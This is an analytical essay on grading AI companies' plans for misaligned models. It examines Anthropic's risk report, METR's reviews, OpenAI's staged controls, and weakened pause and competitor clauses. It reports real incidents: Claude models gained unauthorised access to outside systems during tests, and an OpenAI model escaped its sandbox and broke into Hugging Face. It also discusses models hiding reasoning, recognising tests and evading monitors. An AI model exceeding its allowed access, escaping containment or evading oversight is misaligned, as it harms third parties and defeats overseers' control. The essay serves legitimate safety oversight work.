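Companies also write separate documents to satisfy regulators, and these can be weaker on internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's equivalent document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. This approach leaves the most worrying kind of use to the company's discretion, though flexibility may be a fair reason to keep detailed procedures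 out of a legal filing.

### How a weak argument can satisfy a plan

A company could have met a plan like xAI's without making its model any safer. Suppose it asks the model 1,000 questions that tempt it to lie, and the model lies in 80 answers. The company then adds an instruction to be honest, and the number drops to 20, which is below its limit. A scheming model could produce the same result, because telling the truth on a test wouldn't hinder its goals. The improvement may be real and useful to customers, but it is very weak evidence about what the model would do with access to the company's servers.

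OpenAI's mixed list created a similar problem. If a company may choose among several arguments, its plan is only as demanding as the easiest one. For example, one option might be to show that the model behaved well in tests, and another might be a control argument, which relies on safeguards. The control argument takes much more work, so a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to use the argument from tests. Stein-Perlman predicted that OpenAI would likely rely on the confused options, and thought most companies' misalignment plans were so weak or vague that the companies would claim to be complying even if they were being unsafe.

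It also matters who decides that an argument is good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can approve or reject them, while a committee of the board oversees the process. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group, but the decision would still stay within the company. Where a plan offers alternatives, a grader should mark it by its weakest option until the company commits to a stronger one.

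### Anthropic's case, claim by claim

Anthropic began writing cases about misalignment before its policy required one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for possible future obligations. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally with access to an unredacted draft (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

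The rating has risen since. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from Mythos Preview at very low, but higher than for previous models. The August 2026 Risk Report raised the rating to low. That report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, called Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally. Including Model 2 is an improvement on assessments that consider only the models customers can use.

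Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. Honest mistakes do not count. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs in such narrow circumstances that testers could plausibly miss it. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers most important, such as undermining safety research, escaping the company's control or interfering with governments' decisions.

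For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

Expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would then cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is true by definition, so the case depends on whether the values are right. Anthropic defends them with eight claims. The objections below come from Mowshowitz.

| Claim | Anthropic's main reason | Objection |
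|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they are poor at hiding their reasoning and actions | Models may recognise the tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Staff have seen misbehaviour, but none that they consider catastrophic | Reasonable, but only for catastrophic harm |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models showed none, and training or testing would probably have revealed it | A dangerous model would be especially likely to distort the tests |
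| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar to Claim 3, with less confidence | Depends mostly on past experience |
| 5. Safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would have to try repeatedly, and staff would notice at least once | Staff already tolerate some misbehaviour, so a serious attempt might not stand out |
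| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Some safeguards might still work | If nobody had detected it, the safeguards would probably have failed already |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Anthropic looked for other routes and found none that changed the result | Planning for eight expected dangers reveals little about unexpected ones |
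| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It would be hard to do unnoticed, and few people would want to | If this risk is "low", the total cannot be "very low" |

Claims 2 to 6 cover the eight routes, Claim 7 covers everything outside them, and Claim 8 covers misalignment that someone creates on purpose. Claim 1 supports most of the others, because the absence of alarming behaviour is good evidence that a model has no alarming goals only if the model cannot act covertly.

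A grader should therefore not treat the claims as eight separate pieces of evidence. If four claims each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all four would fail together about once in 160,000 cases. If all four depended on Claim 1, and Claim 1 had a 5% chance of being wrong, they would fail together once in 20 cases. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail without Claim 1.

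Anthropic lists four limitations, each a way its case could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Their relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. This list is considerably more useful than the 2025 promise because it suggests what an outside investigator should look for. The case would be easier to grade if Anthropic also said how much evidence on each point would change its rating.

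Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and published the review. One concern in the review was that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to suit the measure. This is a good point, but a company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, particularly on whether that company's models can be trusted.

The final rating partly reflected uncertainty. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because of recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz rejects several of the claims but agrees with the rating for present models.

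### Whether Anthropic would notice

Those incidents are directly relevant to Claim 5. If Anthropic had an independent 10% chance of noticing each of 30 sabotage attempts, it would have about a 96% chance of noticing at least one. But if a single gap in its records hid all 30, it would notice none.

Anthropic has had such a gap. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have gone online. That search missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while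 gathering material for METR. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, and no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that few similar cases remain in those records, although it depends partly on how reliably Claude judges other Claude models. It is much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that looks different from the known cases.

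Mowshowitz takes the late discovery as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model. The comparison is imperfect, since Claim 5 mainly concerns everyday use inside the company, where monitoring may be better than it was in these tests. Still, the incident involved an older, weaker model and went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it partly because an outsider had asked for data. The assessment also left out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported in its own tests of Mythos 5, one of the two models the Risk Report covers. Anthropic said it planned to assess that incident later.

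A company may also explain away whatever it finds. Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress to see the incidents as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and had later retreated from this. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. The error explains how Claude reached the internet, but Anthropic still has to explain what Claude did there. A grader could ask a company to state in advance which kinds of incident would lower its confidence, so that it cannot later classify each new one as harmless.

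### METR's review

On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

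A scorecard should grade the present risk separately from the quality of the lab's argument that the risk is low. On METR's account, Anthropic would do reasonably well on present risk and poorly on its argument. A tracker that recorded only "METR agrees that risk is low" would omit the most useful information, which is why METR agrees. An argument from limited capability gets weaker with every stronger model, while an argument from good safeguards might hold for several. The capability limits may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

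The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, so this power does not seem to have softened the criticism here. But a grader cannot know whether a company would allow a harsher review to be published unchanged.

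Anthropic has since given outsiders much more access. In October it began to let a six-person METR team use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and it has no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis, as the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

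The public therefore got a better-informed verdict but saw less of the evidence behind it. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra also considers companies' present claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify cleanly, and would rather outsiders produce new evidence than check those claims one by one. Anthropic has a respectable reason for redacting, since faster rivals could make everyone less safe, but redacting also protects its commercial position. A scorecard can account for this by grading separately what evaluators may see and what they may publish.

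### OpenAI's staged reviews

After the August pause, OpenAI tightened its controls on models still in development. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI called these "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

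OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in a contained environment without live internet access. Once staff start to use the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and after release it adds protection against misuse. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. If something goes wrong in research, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

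The trigger is much better than the one Stein-Perlman criticised in 2025. Anyone can tell whether a frontier training run is under way or whether staff have begun to use a model, whereas a capability threshold depends on tests that may miss the capability. The new rules also apply during the months when outsiders have no access. The rules are less clear about what OpenAI must show at each review, and a company can complete a lot of structured documentation without making a convincing argument. A grader should look for a completed safety case that outsiders have been free to criticise before giving OpenAI as much credit as Anthropic.

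The 35-second figure measures only the time from an order to a stop. The longer delay is likely to come before anyone gives the order, and in Anthropic's oldest known incident it was about seven months. OpenAI could provide a more useful number by staging incidents without warning its staff and timing the response from the start of each incident.

### Grades for existential safety

The AI Safety Index comes closest to this subject in its existential safety domain, where no company scored above a D+ in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the companies' reliance on studying models' inner workings (interpretability) and reading their written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

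The slogan is right about some dangers but too broad for others. Anthropic's Risk Report distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones. If a model secretly spoils a set of safety experiments, staff who find out in time can discard the results and start again, so detection prevents most of the harm. But finding out the next day may not help if a model has copied itself to computers outside the company. Detection also helps only if the company acts on it. OpenAI stopped training after its model escaped, but the Institute could not tell which body inside DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. A company also needs some way to detect misalignment to learn whether its preventive measures worked.

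METR's review nonetheless supports the reviewers' broader complaint. If Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than it looks and its methods might miss a higher risk, the company cannot count on detection even where it would be enough. The reviewers' advice that Anthropic take prevention as seriously as detection therefore seems sound.

The grades are less useful as a measure of misalignment plans in particular. Of the four indicators in this domain, one covers a company's strategy and another covers its internal monitoring and controls. The other two cover technical research and support for research elsewhere. The attempts reviewers considered constructive include Anthropic's classifiers, which mainly prevent misuse, and OpenAI's call for new governance institutions. The Index's evidence cutoff also came before Anthropic's August report and OpenAI's November measures. OpenAI's grade may well rise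 a little in the next edition, but METR's verdict gives little reason to expect a large improvement in Anthropic's.

Companies might reply that nobody could get an A, because nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. Stein-Perlman agrees that misalignment is largely an open problem, but thinks the companies could still be doing much better. Low marks are appropriate if the grade measures how far a company is from safety, but they are less helpful to someone who wants to know which companies are trying. In the current Index, Meta, whose framework includes provisions on loss of control, gets the same F as Mistral, whose leaders have at times dismissed the danger altogether. A tracker could add a second mark for steps that any developer can take today, such as testing a model before staff use it widely, publishing the argument that it is safe and inviting outsiders to challenge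 that argument.

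## Testing whether a promised safeguard is specified and credible

A grader cannot test a safeguard that does not exist yet, but can test the promise to build it. Seven questions cover most of what matters:

1. Could an outsider tell when the promise takes effect?
2. Is it clear what result the company must achieve?
3. Is there a deadline?
4. Who checks whether the company has kept the promise?
5. What happens if the company fails?
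6. Who may change or waive the promise, and on what grounds?
7. Is costly work visibly under way?

Questions 1 to 3 establish whether a promise is specified, meaning two outsiders would agree on whether the company had kept it. Questions 4 to 7 help show whether it is credible, meaning there is reason to expect the company to keep it.

Suppose a company promises to strengthen its monitoring as its models improve. Even a trivial change would count, so nobody could show that the company had broken this promise. A specified version might require the company's monitors to catch at least 95 of 100 sabotage attempts staged by an outside team before staff use a new model to write code. Anyone who saw the results could tell whether the company had kept the promise. But the company could still delete it a week before a launch, so credibility needs a separate grade.

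A deadline can be tied to an event, such as "before release". This is often better than a date, which may be too late if models improve faster than the company expected. A grader shouldn't average the answers on specification, because a clear trigger and a firm date are of little use if nobody knows what the company has to achieve.

### Four promises compared

The table applies the questions to four real promises. Google DeepMind's entry reflects its framework as of August 2025, so a grader should check the current text before copying the entry.

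| Question | Anthropic: internal red-teaming as good as its bug bounties | OpenAI: stricter controls on work with Astra | Google DeepMind: security levels for model weights | Anthropic: delay if it has a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | None needed; work began in 2026 | Partly clear; OpenAI judges whether it can rule out a Critical capability | Partly clear; depends on DeepMind's own tests | Unclear; depends on rivals' unreleased models |
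| 2. Result | Mostly clear | Types of control listed, but not how strong they must be | Clear; uses RAND's levels | "A strong argument" that risk is contained |
| 3. Deadline | 1 January 2027 | Before paused work resumes | Unclear | Before development or deployment continues |
| 4. Who checks | Anthropic | OpenAI's safety group and a board committee | DeepMind | Anthropic, possibly with an outside reviewer |
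| 5. Failure | Anthropic must discuss it in a Risk Report | Work stays paused | None if DeepMind has not adopted the level | Development and deployment wait |
| 6. Change or waiver | Anthropic may revise its goals | OpenAI's leaders may reject the safety group's advice | DeepMind may take account of what others do | The board may change the policy; the duty ends with the lead |
| 7. Costly work | Yes; reported complete in October 2026 | Yes; includes monitoring that adds about 20% to computing | Little public evidence | Hard to judge before the trigger |

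Anthropic's red-teaming goal does best. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed and abandoned targets, preserves the goal's wording of 19 February 2026, which focused on the chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic promised to report whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, and said it was moderately confident of success.

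In October, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal almost three months early. Its automated system and the bounty participants had attacked three generations of classifier with the same eight questions, which gave 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

This is good evidence that Anthropic did what it promised, but the company designed, ran and scored the test itself. It says it will publish a longer account, which should explain how it scored the submissions. The 24 comparisons also provide less evidence than 24 independent ones would, because a system that beats people on a question against one classifier will probably beat them on the same question against the next. Anthropic hoped the method would help it stay ahead of attackers working for states, and beating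 bounty participants doesn't show that the method can do this.

OpenAI's promise followed a warning about Astra, an unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

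OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI was sensible to act when it could not rule out the danger, because waiting for proof could have taken months. But an outsider cannot tell from a list of controls how well they must work. AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had similarly objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance.

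OpenAI became more specific eleven days later. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to require monitoring that samples every token (a word or piece of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring increases the computing needed by about a fifth, and OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training. Few companies would accept the extra computing and the pause for a promise they did not take seriously.

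The same episode exposed a weakness in triggers based on capability. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new rule still takes effect at a level of capability, although comparing a model with Sol is probably easier than predicting what harm it could cause. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so trackers will have to apply the questions again to the new text.

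DeepMind's security levels have a clear standard written outside the company, but they are only recommendations. They should get credit for specification and very little for credibility, the reverse of OpenAI's controls.

### Anthropic's promise to delay

The last promise in the table comes from an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

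A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double speed it would grow 81-fold, since two years of progress would fit into one.

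Both tests are so strict that a model could be extremely useful to a terrorist without meeting either. Anthropic said that with Fable 5 it was the only company whose model offered such help, but being the only one does not trigger the promise. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the appendix's scenarios applies. It would need to know how close its rivals are to a model they may be keeping secret.

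Even if the trigger is met, Anthropic's duty to delay ends once its lead is no longer "significant". A six-month lead would therefore give it at most about six months, and perhaps less. That may be enough to finish a nearly complete safeguard, but it would not be enough for security measures that take years to build.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's policy now requires it to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the first version included the red-teaming goal. The Anthropic list on 19 October 2026 was as follows.

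| Area | Goal | Target date | Could an outsider tell whether Anthropic had met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Yes |
| Safeguards | Investigate attacks automatically, starting with possible cyberattacks on some products | 1 January 2027 | Partly; "minimal" human involvement has no figure |
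| Several areas | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Only with access to the records |
| Policy | Publish proposals on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Yes, but an explanation is enough |
| Security | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements | 1 July 2027 | Only with access to the list |
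| Alignment | No dated goal at present | — | — |

The policy goals are the easiest to check and probably the easiest to meet. Outsiders can learn much less about the goals that protect a model directly. Anthropic's full-time employees can read the whole Roadmap, though, so they can more easily notice if the company quietly lowers its aims. An outside auditor with the same access could report how many items Anthropic had finished without revealing what they were.

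The empty row for alignment is the most worrying. Anthropic had a goal, due on 1 October 2026, to systematically check its training data and its models' behaviour against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It retired the goal on 19 October. Anthropic says it did most of the work but tested its arguments for alignment less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routine checks of the training data after they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

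Stopping a check that adds nothing is reasonable. But Anthropic is still considering its next alignment goals, and for now its only specific promise in this area is to keep the public constitution up to date. A tracker should mark the area as having no current target, even if it credits Anthropic's completed work.

Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as public targets on which it will openly grade itself, and says they are not "hard commitments". It promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because Anthropic can't meet it. That is weaker than forbidding such changes, but it gives staff and outsiders a standard to cite. Anthropic also has to discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap in its Risk Reports, so abandoning a goal at least requires an explanation.

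### The February 2026 rewrite

Public goals of this kind are new to Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Many of the stronger safeguards became recommendations, and Anthropic dropped both ASL-4 and the general promise to pause. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification should not raise Anthropic's mark on question 5.

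Anthropic did not reduce the ASL-3 protections already in force, and it added some duties an outsider can check. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. About once a year, it must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review will not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

Anthropic also has to disclose more if it justifies a risky release by pointing to its competitors. Suppose it concludes that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to continue because its own model adds little to that risk. It must compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and explain the benefits of continuing. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Normally the chief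 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can approve it themselves.

### Anthropic's argument for the change

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy and in a post announcing version 3.0. They amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers, so one company cannot keep it low alone.
2. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.
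3. Some of the safeguards that future models will need may be impossible for one company to achieve.
4. An unconditional promise to have those safeguards could therefore force a harmful pause, or tempt the company to weaken its definitions so that it could comply.

Anthropic concludes that it should promise only what it can achieve alone, and press for the rest through example, research and public policy.

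The first premise is clearly true, but Anthropic could still be adding a great deal of risk itself. If its model escapes or someone steals the weights, better behaviour by other companies won't undo the harm. A company with the most capable model can also add more to the total risk than one that is catching up.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's next model would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and its rivals' models would add 5. If Anthropic paused and the rivals' share rose to 6 because they faced less pressure to be careful, the total would fall from about 7 to 6. If their share rose to 8, the pause would make everyone less safe. Any defence of the premise needs a reason to expect the larger increase. Anthropic gives no estimate, and it acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not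 yet arisen".

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is weak evidence against the premise. The company stopped some of its training for about two weeks and remained a leading developer. Short pauses may set a developer back much less than Anthropic's argument implies, but we can infer little from this about a pause of a year or more, which some of the missing safeguards might require.

In GovAI's article on the rewrite, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue that pausing would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. Calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then defending a release would probably have much less effect. Anthropic leaves this possible benefit of pausing out of its argument.

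The third premise is strongest for SL5, which Anthropic uses as its example. But as GovAI points out, the standard that Anthropic moved from its commitments to its recommendations was SL4. SL4 is also difficult, and a company that adopts it alone might fall behind, but that doesn't show that one company can't meet it. A policy could have kept SL4 as a commitment and treated only SL5 as something one company can't achieve alone.

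The fourth premise has better support. A company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, while admitting that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Despite that conclusion, it published a report on the risk of sabotage. This shows how uncertain the judgement had become, but not that the incentive affected it.

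Another problem with the fourth premise is that the old promise was always conditional. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals did not have equivalent ones. The choice in 2026 was therefore between two conditional policies. The old one required Anthropic to keep strong safeguards unless it could show that a competitor lacked them, whereas the new one lets it keep a lower level unless it has evidence that it leads or that its competitors are well protected. Because good evidence about rivals is scarce, each policy's default level of safeguards will often be the one that applies.

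If the underlying problem is a lack of coordination, common rules would solve it better than either policy. GovAI thinks Anthropic's own logic should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic took a step towards this in October by adding two policy goals to its Roadmap. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, also proposes a starting point for safety standards shared by all developers. These proposals do not bind anyone, so they are not yet a reason to raise either company's grade.

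### Moving the goalposts

Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index accused Anthropic of moving the goalposts. The dates of its policy changes give the charge some support.

| Date | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | ASL-3 came into force days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job and the affirmative case it required | Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that this ability was getting harder to rule out |
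| 26 May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two weeks later |
| 8 July 2026 | Clarified that steady progress would not cross the automated research threshold, even if AI was greatly speeding up research | METR later thought Anthropic's models might already have passed an earlier warning level |

All four changes made it easier for Anthropic to avoid a stricter requirement. One innocent explanation for the timing is that people read a rule most closely when it is about to apply, so they are likely to find its faults then. Anthropic says the July wording better captures its concern about AI progress that keeps accelerating. It also made some changes that constrain it more. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and in July it promised to disclose every redaction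 in the reports' public versions.

Mowshowitz criticizes the May change for considering only one route to a new weapon, and this criticism does not depend on Anthropic's motives. A model might help an existing team of experts work much faster without replacing any of them. The public probably lost little protection at the time because of Anthropic's restrictions on biology. But Anthropic was free not to impose those restrictions, so a scorecard should not count them as evidence of a stronger promise.

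A tracker can check whether a company has weakened its safeguard requirements by grading each new model under both the company's current policy and the one in force six months earlier. If the older policy would have required stronger safeguards, the tracker should report that alongside the company's explanation. Readers could then see the effect of the change without having to decide why the company made it.

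GovAI defends the rewrite by arguing that honesty about limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. Its two writers initially disliked the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports would make its plans easier to judge. The answers to the seven questions partly support their view. The old promise had a serious consequence for failure, but its required result was vague for the highest levels and the company could waive it. Several of the new goals are smaller but much easier to check.

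Honesty is a good reason to remove a promise the company cannot keep, but not one it merely finds burdensome. GovAI suggests promises that Anthropic could have made with fairly little difficulty, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. The rewrite may also have made Anthropic's remaining promises less credible, because readers have now seen the company drop its best-known one. Anthropic had let many people believe that promise was firmer than it was under the footnote, and could have corrected them years earlier, when doing so would have looked less convenient.

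### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards, or drop a pause, because its rivals lack comparable ones. OpenAI announced its current clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table compares it with Google DeepMind's August 2025 clause and with successive versions of Anthropic's.

| Clause | What must be true of rivals | What the company may or must do | Conditions |
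|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One is scaling so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its own restrictions | Only in an "extreme emergency" in which AI would help with defence |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | One has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Must make a substantial effort to persuade the US government to regulate |
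| OpenAI, since April 2025 | One has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements | Must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Others have not adopted similar measures | May decide not to adopt its recommended measures | No test of how many others or how similar |
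| Anthropic, since February 2026: it leads | None will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until it can make a strong safety argument | Ends when the lead is no longer significant |
| Anthropic, since February 2026: rivals are careful | All that have, or will soon have, such a model can make strong safety arguments | Must delay until it matches or exceeds their overall protection | Relies on Anthropic's best assessment |

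OpenAI's clause has the best conditions. The company has to confirm what the rival did before it lowers any safeguards, so it should keep them if it is unsure. Outsiders would also know that it had used the clause. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could in principle remove most of its own and still meet that condition. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but a company's own contribution to risk looks smaller as its competitors become more dangerous. OpenAI would also be judging its own contribution while under pressure to release a product.

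DeepMind's clause is the weakest because it could apply almost all the time. Some developer will nearly always lack a given safeguard, and DeepMind doesn't have to show that the other developer's gap makes its own safeguard pointless.

Unlike the others, Anthropic's current clauses require it to do more in certain circumstances. It also promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar or lower cost, though it doesn't have to delay anything while it tries. GovAI thinks this could help start a race to the top, and other companies could easily copy it. A tracker could check this promise by picking one safeguard that a rival has published and asking Anthropic whether it has matched the safeguard.

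Anthropic's two duties to delay don't cover the case it fears most, a close race with a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and one competitor both develop a model that can automate AI research, and the competitor has weak safeguards. The first duty doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second doesn't apply either, because the competitor can't make a strong safety argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it has not promised to.

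The Index's reviewers think Meta and DeepMind have also weakened their promises to pause. GovAI had warned that companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to do this. The reviewers' finding doesn't show that Meta and DeepMind did so, since they faced the same competition as Anthropic and might have made the changes anyway. If a tracker gives points for a pause clause, its graders should reread the clause and its exceptions before scoring each edition.

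## Checking whether safeguards will be ready in time: the case of ASL-4

A company can describe a safeguard precisely, fully intend to build it and still finish too late. A safeguard that takes L months to build will be ready in time only if the company gets a warning, and starts work, at least L months before a model has the dangerous capability.

The company can make up for a late warning by holding the model back:

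Months of warning + months of pause ≥ months needed to build the safeguard

If a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the company gets only 6 months' warning that a model will need it, the company must either pause for 12 months or run the model without the safeguard for that long. A promise to pause therefore matters most for safeguards that take a long time to build, and a company that withdraws the promise has to start building earlier to offer the same protection.

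ASL-4 is a good test of this condition. Anthropic announced the level in 2023, tied it to slow and expensive security work, and dropped it in February 2026. Less than nine months later, Anthropic said it had met a newer version of the threshold for which it had planned ASL-4 security.

### Build times and forecasts

A grader can sometimes find both numbers in published documents. RAND's Sella Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year programme for protection against the most capable states, so L is 24 to 36 months. The forecast comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, where the company wrote in May 2026 that powerful AI "may be developed" within one to two years. The table assumes work on the protection began that month.

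| Build time | Powerful AI after 12 months | Powerful AI after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months late | Just in time |
| 36 months | 24 months late | 12 months late |

The protection will be ready in time only if it takes the shortest estimated time to build and powerful AI arrives at the latest estimated date. To have it ready for powerful AI in May 2027, the builders would have had to start between May 2024 and May 2025.

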